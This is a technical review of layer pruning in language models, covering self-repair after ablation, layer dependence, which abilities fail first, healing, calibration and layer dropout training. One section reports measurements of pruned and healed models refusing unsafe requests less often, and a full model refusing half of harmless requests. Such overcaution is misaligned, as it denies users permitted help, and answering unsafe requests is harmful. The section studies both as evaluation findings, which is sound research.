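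This is good evidence against a sudden switch, and it fits both the proportional response that McGrath and colleagues measured and Oskin's finding that most of what a small model adds pushes away from its eventual prediction. But the main test covered only true/false verdicts, and the 81 components all had weights that promote or suppress words related to truth. The line holds only between the two natural values, and setting a component to zero can put it outside that range.

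Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things because Ahmad and colleagues swapped one natural value for another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the running total, while Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair on the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. These models have heads that find the right name and raise its logit, and later suppression heads that push the leading name back down. The harm from removing name-finding heads can be split exactly:

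harm = direct effect removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of rescaling

Removing the same number of heads reduces the margin between the two names by different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits before repair. In the smallest model, repair restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin slightly larger than before. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. One reason is that suppression heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release.

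They then removed about 0.8 logits and froze some of the later heads at their outputs from the intact run, so those heads could not respond. The table shows four of the six models. Negative harm means the margin grew.

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Harm | Harm, backup heads frozen | Harm, backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
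| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The largest model still has useful backup heads, since freezing them raised the harm by 0.30. But the net response of all its remaining heads was only 0.07, so other heads may have shifted in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

The trend may not hold for other tasks, since larger Llama 2 models and larger image transformers tolerated losing whole layers at least as well as smaller ones.

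Repair also stops being enough as a cut grows. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes a test that masked the heads retrieving information from the context at each step. Other heads began retrieving in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked.

### Why single deletions understate importance

A deletion test measures only the loss that remains after repair. For the head in the worked example above, it would miss 60% of the direct effect.

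Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on the name task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2-small lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

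Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup and a useless component can look identical in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove the main heads first, retest each remaining head, and rank the heads by how much their effect has grown. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 other heads in GPT-2-small. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by deleting each one from the intact network. Holding the normalization fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so rescaling did not create the result.

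Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to the search for important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Choosing what to cut is harder, because the candidates are the components with low scores, and backups score low. A method that scores every head once and removes the lowest-scoring ones could remove a main head together with its backup. Scoring again after each round of removals reduces that risk.

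### What later layers use

Direct effects cover only the score of a particular token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer's whole output depends on each earlier layer. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and compared what each later layer l added to the running total in the two runs:

change in layer l = |normal addition − addition without s| / |normal addition|

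A value of 0 means that layer l added the same thing in both runs. The measure uses the largest value over all positions and prompts, so that even an occasional dependence counts.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed this much less, but altered the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one. Layers in the second half therefore seem to make largely separate contributions to the prediction. This agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that a late layer moved one place adds roughly what it added before.

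A layer's work on one token can also affect later tokens, because attention lets later positions read from earlier ones. To measure this effect, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the change at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few at the very top. Logit lens readings also start to approach the final prediction at about the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens.

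If this holds widely, an operator could skip second-half layers while the model reads a prompt and run them only where it has to predict a token. But the experiment skipped one layer at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when half the network is skipped. The main analyses also used only ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. A sample that small can miss a dependence that arises on rare inputs, even when the measure takes the largest value. Csordás and colleagues report the main results for other Llama and Qwen models too, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

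These results seem to conflict with the Hydra effect, in which late blocks clearly respond to a missing layer. The two measures probably detect different changes. A block's output has thousands of channels, and a change that is small relative to the whole output can still be large in the one direction that sets a particular token's logit.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

Methods that spend less compute on easy inputs assume that harder inputs need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples per level, which is enough to detect a large change but perhaps not a small one.

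They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar work over more layers. This supports comparing cuts by the share of layers removed.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the depth at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. As a share of the network, that depth changed little with model size, task difficulty or training for long step-by-step reasoning, but it depended heavily on the measure used. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on a common-sense test, it fell at 69%, 95% or 97% of the layers, depending on the measure. For one small model, a single measure gave layer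 20 on that test and layer 1 on GSM8K. An operator cannot use these figures to determine how many layers are safe to skip.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. Their prompts describe family relations, and the model must combine two to ten of them to infer another. Each answer is a single token, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured effects across many answer tokens. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, logit-lens accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The difference was clearer in models that Curth and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch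 on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

Current models may therefore use somewhat more depth for some hard problems, but the evidence is limited, and the effect seems to depend on training.

### Middle layers and reasoning

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same skip-and-compare measure, mainly to Qwen3-8B, and concluded that the middle layers matter most for reasoning. Skipping a middle layer disturbed later layers more than skipping an early or late one did, even when they skipped it only while the model read the prompt.

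They supported this with two other tests. In the first, they trained classifiers to recognize patterns such as ABBA from what each layer adds, using one set of words ("cat dog dog cat"), and tested them on another ("oil pig pig oil"). The classifiers transferred best in the middle layers. In the second, they scored attention heads by whether pairs of them jointly carried information that neither carried alone, and the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing the highest-scoring heads first from Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy faster than removing heads at random, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first lowered it least.

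Both studies find that the last layers have little influence on what other layers compute. They differ on the early layers, which Csordás and colleagues count as influential and Zhang, Shen and colleagues do not, and neither study settles the question. Zhang, Shen and colleagues collected their head activations from only ten GSM8K problems and reduced each head's output to its size, which discards most of what it contains. Their head-removal test is stronger evidence because it measured accuracy, but it shows that certain heads matter more than others, not where a boundary between layers lies.

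A layer can have little influence on later layers and still be needed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes from deletion tests that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning, and *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) traces much of the loss in mathematical performance to the deletion of a few layers, such as layer 23 in Qwen models. These findings are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' results because a model writes out a mathematical solution one token at a time, so a layer that only improves the current prediction still acts on every step.

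## Which abilities fail first, and what healing restores

A layer can have little influence on later layers and still be essential for arithmetic, so measurements inside a network do not predict which abilities a cut will destroy. Researchers find out by removing several layers, testing each ability, healing the model and testing again. As more layers are removed, language models tend to keep their scores on factual multiple-choice questions much longer than their ability to do mathematics or call software tools. Healing restores performance on ordinary text far better than on arithmetic.

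### Removing a span and healing the join

Gromov and colleagues cut seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They had argued that a span of layers is safe to remove if the running total barely changes across it, so they looked for spans where the totals at the two ends point in nearly the same direction. For a span of n layers starting at layer ℓ, the angular distance is

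d = (1/π) · arccos( x(ℓ) · x(ℓ+n) / (|x(ℓ)| · |x(ℓ+n)|) )

Here x(ℓ) is the running total that enters layer ℓ at the last token of a text. The distance d is 0 if the two totals point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For each n, Gromov and colleagues averaged d over a sample of texts and removed the span of n layers with the smallest average. That span was usually among the deeper layers, but spans that included the last layer had some of the largest distances.

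Removing a span of n layers leaves one join, where a layer receives a running total from n layers earlier than it did in training. To heal the join, the researchers trained each cut model for 5,000 updates on C4, a collection of web text, using 164 million tokens for the smaller models and 328 million for the larger ones. They froze the original weights and trained only small matrices added to the feed-forward blocks, so each experiment fit on one GPU.

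On MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after about 45–55% of layers were removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, gave curves of the same shape. Healing delayed the drop on MMLU only slightly but had a larger effect on BoolQ.

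Without healing, the next-token loss on C4 jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy fell to chance. With healing, the loss rose slowly and roughly in proportion to the share of layers removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, the healed loss kept rising slowly until at least 80% of the layers were removed.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which removes the deepest layers except the last one. This quickly ruined the model without healing, but after healing it worked nearly as well as choosing the span by angular distance. They conclude that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the cut and does not teach the model new knowledge. Larger healing matrices lowered Mistral-7B's loss on C4 but also lowered its MMLU accuracy, perhaps because the model was fitting the web text too closely. Lower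 loss on the healing text is therefore a poor guide to whether other abilities have recovered.

On two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag, Llama-2-70B lost accuracy with any cut at all. GSM8K consists of school-level math problems, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Gromov and colleagues thought the deeper layers might be needed for reasoning, or small errors might accumulate whenever the model writes a long answer. To tell which was right, they gave the model a version of MMLU in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of cuts, which favours the reasoning explanation. But the full model scored only about 43% on this version, against 69% on the ordinary one, so the test had much less room to show damage.

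### Why one cut looks smooth on one measure and abrupt on another

This is partly because accuracy is the coarser measure, since it changes only when the top answer does. In an invented example, a question has two answers, and the right one leads by 2 in the full model's logits. Every 10% of layers removed shrinks the lead by 0.4.

| Layers removed | Lead of the right answer | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
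| 0% | 2.0 | 0.13 | right |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.26 | right |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.51 | right |
| 60% | −0.4 | 0.91 | wrong |

The loss rises at every step, but the answer changes only once, at 50%, so accuracy on a single question changes abruptly. Across a thousand questions with different leads, the answers would change at different points, and average accuracy would decline gradually. If average accuracy instead collapses suddenly, this suggests that most questions depend on something they share, which the cut eventually breaks.

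The shared element could be the answer format. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which layers to delete. One method removed ten of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, and the resulting model gave only 6% of its probability to the four answer letters and answered "A" to 80% of the questions. Other cuts to the same model, and to Llama-3.1-8B, left 80–93% of the probability on the letters, but accuracy was still only 24–28%. Those models could follow the format but chose the right letter about as often as chance, so a score near 25% can't show whether a model has lost the answer format or the ability to pick the right answer.

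The loss is also averaged over all tokens, and few tokens in web text resemble an answer to an exam question. A model can therefore relearn ordinary text during healing and keep a low average loss without recovering the ability to answer. This is only a partial explanation, and Gromov and colleagues list as an open question why healing removes the jump in the loss but not the jump in accuracy.

Accuracy on mathematical word problems, by contrast, tends to fall early, because a solution usually needs every step to be right. Errors compound over steps as they do over tokens, so a small loss of accuracy per step can cause a large overall fall from the first cut in compute onwards. This cannot explain the HellaSwag results, because there the model only has to pick an ending.

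*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) tested arithmetic without written solutions, using questions such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%. The pruned models had therefore lost some arithmetic ability, apart from any errors that accumulate over long answers. In one worked solution, a pruned model correctly reasoned that 32 chickens each lay six eggs a day, but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

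The same study removed single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered scores on math and programming, but the quality of short news summaries hardly changed unless the deletion made the model's text generally incoherent. Some of the failed programs had unbalanced parentheses, which became much more common when layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B was missing. Cut models often repeat themselves, but repetition does not explain all these failures. The Qwen and Llama models still wrote fluent text near their worst drops, and deleting layer 24 of Mistral-7B made the model ramble on after a valid answer without lowering its scores.

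### Six abilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues compared six abilities in four cut models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and OLMo families, all trained to follow instructions. Small models like these can run on phones and laptops, where they may act as agents that call other software. The six tests cover:

- writing data in a required format
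- calling the right software function with the right arguments
- following instructions
- solving GSM8K problems
- refusing unsafe requests while answering harmless ones
- answering MMLU questions

The researchers removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input: two of 16 in Llama and OLMo, four of 24 in SmolLM2, and seven of 28 in Qwen. They chose these numbers to keep the damage measurable, because removing four of Llama's 16 layers had reduced five of the six abilities to their floor. Since the share of layers removed differs between models, the table shows the order in which abilities fail within a model, but not which model is most robust. It gives retention before healing, corrected for the score expected from guessing, which is 0.25 for knowledge and 0.5 for refusal.

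| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Required format | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Following instructions | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Function calling and mathematics kept at most 7% of their score in every model. Without the correction for guessing, knowledge (0.57–0.87) and refusal (0.75–0.85) would look like the most robust abilities. Before correction, the order of damage was nearly the same in all four models, with an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. Correction lowers this to 0.62. The evidence supports a common pattern across models for function calling and mathematics, but not much of one for the other four abilities.

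A lighter cut gave a similar result. Llama without one layer kept at least 75% of every ability except mathematics, which fell to 35%. Qwen without four of its 28 layers had already lost function calling and mathematics almost completely.

Function calls may fail so early because they have to be exactly right. After the main cut, only 6% of Llama's attempted calls and none of Qwen's were even well-formed. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) found a milder version of this in compressed models that turn spoken-style commands into instructions for household devices. The models lost the specific details of a command before its general intent.

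These findings come from very small models, one rule for choosing layers, and tests of only 150 to 300 questions. The corrected knowledge figure means little for Llama, as explained earlier, or for OLMo, whose full model scored only 0.36 on MMLU. Shrestha et al. and Gromov et al. also found an early loss of mathematics in larger models, but neither study tested function calling.

### What more healing brings back

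Dhoka and colleagues healed the models on a mix of examples for the tested abilities, using answers that the full model wrote. They compared 1 million tokens of healing with 4.48 million, running each three times. The table gives average retention, and the mean covers all six abilities, each capped at 1.

| Model | Function calling, 1M | Function calling, 4.48M | Mathematics, 1M | Mathematics, 4.48M | Mean of six, 1M | Mean of six, 4.48M |
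|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Function calling and mathematics both collapsed after the cut, but function calling mostly recovered within a million tokens of healing, while mathematics did not. The damage an ability suffers therefore does not predict how hard it is to restore. One possible reason is that the cut broke the format of the function calls more than the skill behind them, while calculation needs operations that the missing layers carried out.

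They also tested whether planning could use the healing tokens better. Their planner used 21 short trial runs to estimate how quickly each ability recovers, then divided 1 million tokens among the abilities accordingly. At that budget, the plan improved mathematics in two of the four models. But the trials themselves had used 3.48 million tokens. Using the combined 4.48 million tokens for healing with an even mixture matched or beat every planned version in all four models, though no difference in the mean was statistically significant. The longer healing retained significantly more mathematics in three models, but only the SmolLM2 result remained significant when the test allowed for variation between training runs.

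The planner failed because short trials cannot distinguish an ability that recovers slowly from one that does not recover. In the trials for Qwen and SmolLM2, mathematics appeared to have almost nothing left to gain, so the planner gave it only 4–12% of the tokens, yet it kept improving with longer healing. The choice of which weights to train mattered more than the plan. In three models, training small added matrices in every layer gave a mean retention 0.05 to 0.18 higher than fully retraining the last three layers. In Llama, the two methods were about equal.

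The healing data may have inflated these results, because its mathematics examples came from GSM8K's own training questions. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately used the same questions to heal larger models. They removed a quarter of each model's layers, then retrained all the remaining weights on the full model's solutions to those questions.

| Model | Full model | After the cut | Best score after healing |
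|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not reported | 11.3% |

Healing restored much of the score in two of the models, but none came close to its original performance. With more general healing data, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91% of its score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that require it to write an answer. On the single-token arithmetic questions, healing raised average accuracy from 29% to 51%, still below the original 72.5%.

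Much more healing might close the gap, but the available evidence is discouraging. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published version of Llama-3.1-8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the full model. After some further training on instructions, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. This model differs from theirs in the size of the cut, the choice of layers and the training data, so they treat the result as suggestive and do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

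### Refusal of unsafe requests

Cuts can also change which requests a model refuses. In Dhoka and colleagues' test, the four full models refused 66–97% of unsafe requests, and the cut models refused only 29–51%. Part of the drop may reflect broken text, because the test counts a refusal when one of 27 standard phrases appears near the start of a response, and a model that writes nonsense will seldom produce one. Dhoka and colleagues also did not judge whether the answers to unsafe requests were harmful.

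Healing can move refusals in either direction. The full Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Healing on an even mixture that included refusal examples preserved this excessive caution. The planner assigned no tokens to refusal, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered is (97 + 49)/2 = 73 for the full model and (50 + 94)/2 = 72 for the planned one. These scores are almost identical, although the planned model answers half the unsafe requests and the full model answers only 3%.

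Larger cuts can produce too many refusals as well as too few. In the smart-home tests, one heavily compressed model rejected four out of five valid commands. It would have looked reliable in a test made up only of commands it should reject. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* suggests that a refusal is easier to produce than a valid command, which needs the right device, action and setting.

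The effect on safety also depends on what the operator removes. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed parts of a model specifically to suppress unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. So after each cut, an operator has to measure again how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Layers that are spare only for one purpose

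Most methods for choosing which layers to remove score them on a small sample of text and remove those whose absence does the least harm. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice depends on the sample and the score. They removed seven or nine layers from three 8-billion-parameter models, using seven search methods. They tried to preserve either next-token prediction on C4 or the margin by which the model preferred the right answers to common-sense questions. They did no healing.

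Searches that aimed to preserve next-token prediction mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the models, while those that aimed to preserve common-sense answers removed layers scattered more widely. The table shows the range of results across the seven search methods when they removed seven of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over six question-answering tests.

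| Layers chosen to preserve | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| Next-token prediction | 19.6–21.0 | 57.1–60.3% |
| Common-sense answers | 166–1,370 | 57.7–62.5% |

Removing even the best choice of seven layers roughly doubled perplexity. Choosing which layers to remove based on the common-sense questions made perplexity many times worse but left accuracy about the same, since ranking a few given answers needs much less of the model than writing text. Among cuts chosen for next-token prediction, those with lower perplexity tended to have lower accuracy in five of six comparisons, but this is weak evidence because each comparison covers only seven search methods.

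Kim and colleagues changed the text and the score together, so they cannot say which one caused the difference. The choice of goal affected accuracy no more than the choice of search method did. Their evidence that the goal matters is therefore strong for perplexity and for which layers look removable, but weaker for accuracy.

In exhaustive tests, Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from two models, choosing the layers in several ways, and applied the same simple repair after each cut. They measured accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

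| How they chose the layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| Most similar input and output | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Best results on five other question-answering tests | 48.4% | 37.5% |
| Best results on MMLU practice questions | 67.6% | 75.1% |

The layers that mattered least for Wikipedia text were middle layers that the models needed for MMLU. Removing them from Llama gave a perplexity of 22.6, compared with 39.4 for removing the layers whose input and output were most similar, but it reduced the model's MMLU score to chance. The flat MMLU curves that Gromov and colleagues found therefore show only that one set of layers was dispensable for one test, because their method tends to remove deep layers, which matter little for MMLU. Removing a different set of the same size could have ruined the score.

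Which layers are best to remove also depends on whether the operator repairs the model afterward. Su and colleagues grouped layers in pairs and tested removing every combination of up to six pairs in three models, and up to four pairs in a fourth, for a total of about 53,000 cut models. Apart from a few indispensable pairs, mostly near the start, removing two neighbouring pairs did more damage than the two separate removals combined. When they removed four or more pairs without repair, the best cut was always split into two or three spans, and the best single span gave a perplexity 18–588% higher.

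Su and colleagues repair the network without training. They use least squares to fit one matrix that approximates what the missing span would have passed on, then merge it into the layer before the gap. After this repair, removing the best single span did as well as removing the best possible combination of layers at nine of 18 cut sizes, and came within 5% at 13. One matrix can approximate the joint effect of neighbouring layers, but separate gaps need separate matrices, each fitted as though the rest of the network were intact. An operator who skips layers at run time should therefore spread them out, while one who can repair the model should usually remove a single span. These results were measured with perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the best layers to remove may differ for another task.

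The effect of removing smaller parts of a model also depends on the task. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) identified attention heads that were redundant for a chosen benchmark and removed them. Scores on that benchmark held up or improved, but the models reproduced far fewer passages word for word from their training data. Removing heads at random from GPT-2-XL raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.1 to 146.8, so the selected heads were dispensable for the benchmark, but they also helped the model recall memorized text. In the smart-home tests, removing 70% of a mixture-of-experts model's experts had no significant effect on accuracy. That may partly reflect how narrow household commands are, since a model that also has to write code or discuss history would probably need more experts.

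A claim that a layer is redundant is incomplete unless it names the task, the measure and any healing done after the layer was removed. Cutting layers that seem redundant on Wikipedia text may still damage a model's ability to answer exam questions, and a cut model that scores well on exams may still fail at arithmetic.

### Rare cases and misplaced confidence

An average test score can also hide which inputs are most affected. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 95% of the individual weights from networks that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray dataset has 44,625 training images with its most common label and 88 with its rarest.

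Average precision measures how well the network picks out images of a given category. As weights were removed, it generally fell by 20% sooner for rarer categories, which also lost more overall. The trend appeared with all four methods of choosing which weights to remove, although its strength varied. Since most X-rays show common conditions, a hospital that checked only overall accuracy could miss a serious loss on rare diseases. The experiments removed scattered weights rather than whole layers, so they are only indirect evidence about skipping layers.

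A cut can also make a model's confidence less reliable without changing its answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention blocks, one at a time, from five language models and tested the models on eight datasets. They kept the feed-forward blocks because earlier work had found that removing those reduced accuracy much more. In that work, removing eight attention blocks from Mistral-7B lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feed-forward blocks lowered it to 0.534.

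They measured reliability with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. A model that is 90% confident on 100 questions and answers 70 of them correctly has an error of 0.2 on that group.

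Removing up to eight attention blocks usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. But in Mistral-7B and the Llama models, calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) tended to worsen as more blocks were removed, and it sometimes changed sharply while accuracy barely moved. On tests that ask whether a text is positive or negative, the Qwen models' calibration instead improved even as their accuracy fell slightly. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that these models became less confident as they became less accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

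Accuracy sometimes partly recovered as more attention blocks were removed. On a test of film reviews, Qwen-3 4B fell from 86% to 73% accuracy with eight blocks removed, recovered to 83% with 12 removed, and then dropped to 52%, close to guessing, with 16 removed. An operator who tested only the 12-block cut would have seen a small loss and missed the larger ones at eight and 16 blocks.

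## Networks trained to run at reduced size

Almost all the networks described so far were trained whole and had parts removed only afterward. An engineer who expects cuts can prepare a network for them by leaving out random layers during training or by training a small network inside a larger one. Comparing these networks with ordinary ones also shows how much of the ordinary networks' tolerance to cuts is accidental.

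### Layer dropout, step by step

Layer dropout changes the residual block during training to

y = x + r · m · f(x)

Here m is a random switch that equals 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. When m is 0, the training step skips f, which saves computation, and x passes through unchanged. The factor r = 1/(1 − p) scales up the block's output when it runs. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a block that would normally add 1 to a channel adds 1.25 in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest, so it still adds 1 on average. After training, every block runs with m and r equal to 1.

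Some earlier implementations kept r at 1. Elhoushi and colleagues found that this made the size of the activations depend on the dropout rate, so each rate needed its own tuning. With r = 1/(1 − p), the same learning rate and batch size worked well at most rates. Dropping a separate random set of layers for each text in a training batch also lowered loss, as did dropping a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks together rather than independently. The benefit of dropping whole layers fits with DINOv2, which tolerates losing whole layers better than half-layers.

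The rate can differ between layers:

- Uniform dropout uses the same rate in every layer.
- Rising dropout starts at 0 in the first layer and climbs steadily to a maximum in the last.
- Alternating dropout uses the maximum rate in every second layer and never drops the others.

The rate can also change as training proceeds. If it rises with depth and falls to zero over training, the rate for layer ℓ of L at step t of T, counting both from 0, is

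p = p_max · ℓ/(L − 1) · (1 − t/(T − 1))

In a 40-layer network with a maximum drop rate of 0.8, the last layer is skipped 80% of the time at the start of training, 40% of the time halfway through, and never at the end. The average drop rate over all layers and steps is a quarter of the maximum, or 20%, which saves 20% of the training arithmetic.

### From faster training to adjustable depth

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to train very deep image classifiers. Huang and colleagues reasoned that later layers need the simple features that early layers extract, so they increased the chance of skipping a block with depth, up to 0.5. A network with 54 residual blocks therefore ran about 40 of them on a typical training step. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 20 hours 42 minutes to 15 hours 7 minutes and error from 6.41% to 5.25%.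 On ImageNet it did not improve accuracy, with an error of 21.98% against 21.78% for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues always ran the finished network with all its blocks.

In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) trained transformers to run with fewer layers by randomly dropping whole layers during training, a method they called LayerDrop. In most experiments they dropped each layer with probability 0.2. After training a 16-layer language model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, they removed every other layer. The remaining eight layers had a perplexity of 20.78, which further training lowered only to 20.56. A transformer trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when cut in the same way. Even with LayerDrop, removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially the first or last half of the network.

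On text generation, the cut networks also beat networks of the same depth trained from scratch, at each depth. The advantage was less consistent for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Fan and colleagues cut it to six layers and trained it briefly on each task. It scored 82.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 82.3% for a six-layer model trained from scratch. With three layers, the cut model scored slightly higher on that test but lower on recognizing paraphrases, at 75.1% against 79.4%.

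Fan and colleagues' Wikipedia collection was small enough for a model to overfit, learning quirks of its training text, and random omissions help prevent this. Large language models usually go through their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. Later studies found that dropout raised these models' loss, and most developers abandoned it.

### The best schedule and its cost

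Elhoushi and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker Cerebras, reopened the question in September 2026 with more than 2,400 training runs on models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They compared schedules that save the same amount of training arithmetic. The table shows how much higher validation loss (loss on text held back from training) was than an ordinary model's when each schedule saved 10% of the arithmetic.

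| Rate over depth | Rate over training | 271M | 503M | 906M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant | +1.62% | +1.48% | +1.26% |
| Alternating | Constant | +1.29% | +1.57% | +1.36% |
| Rising | Constant | +1.52% | +1.08% | +1.01% |
| Rising | Rising | +2.75% | +2.95% | +3.15% |
| Rising | Falling | +0.82% | +0.28% | +0.10% |

The best schedule raises the layer dropout rate with depth and lowers it over training. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that heavy dropout at the start makes the network explore more widely, and that it can then converge once dropout becomes rare. A simpler reason may be that the network finishes training with every layer running, as it will be when tested.

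The increase in loss is smaller for larger models and grows with the amount of dropout. Saving 20% with the best schedule raised the loss of the 906-million-parameter model by 1.55%, or about 3% in perplexity. Saving 5% lowered its loss by 0.06%, which could be chance. The increase typically stayed within about 0.5% for models trained on much more text per parameter.

They then trained larger models with the best schedule and much higher maximum rates of 0.6 for 1.8 billion parameters, 0.8 for 3.9 billion and 0.99 for 8.2 billion. The cut networks in the last two columns were not retrained.

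| Model | Training arithmetic saved | Loss, full network | Loss, every other layer skipped | Loss, exit after 75% of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, ordinary | 0% | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8B, layer dropout | 15% | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9B, ordinary | 0% | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
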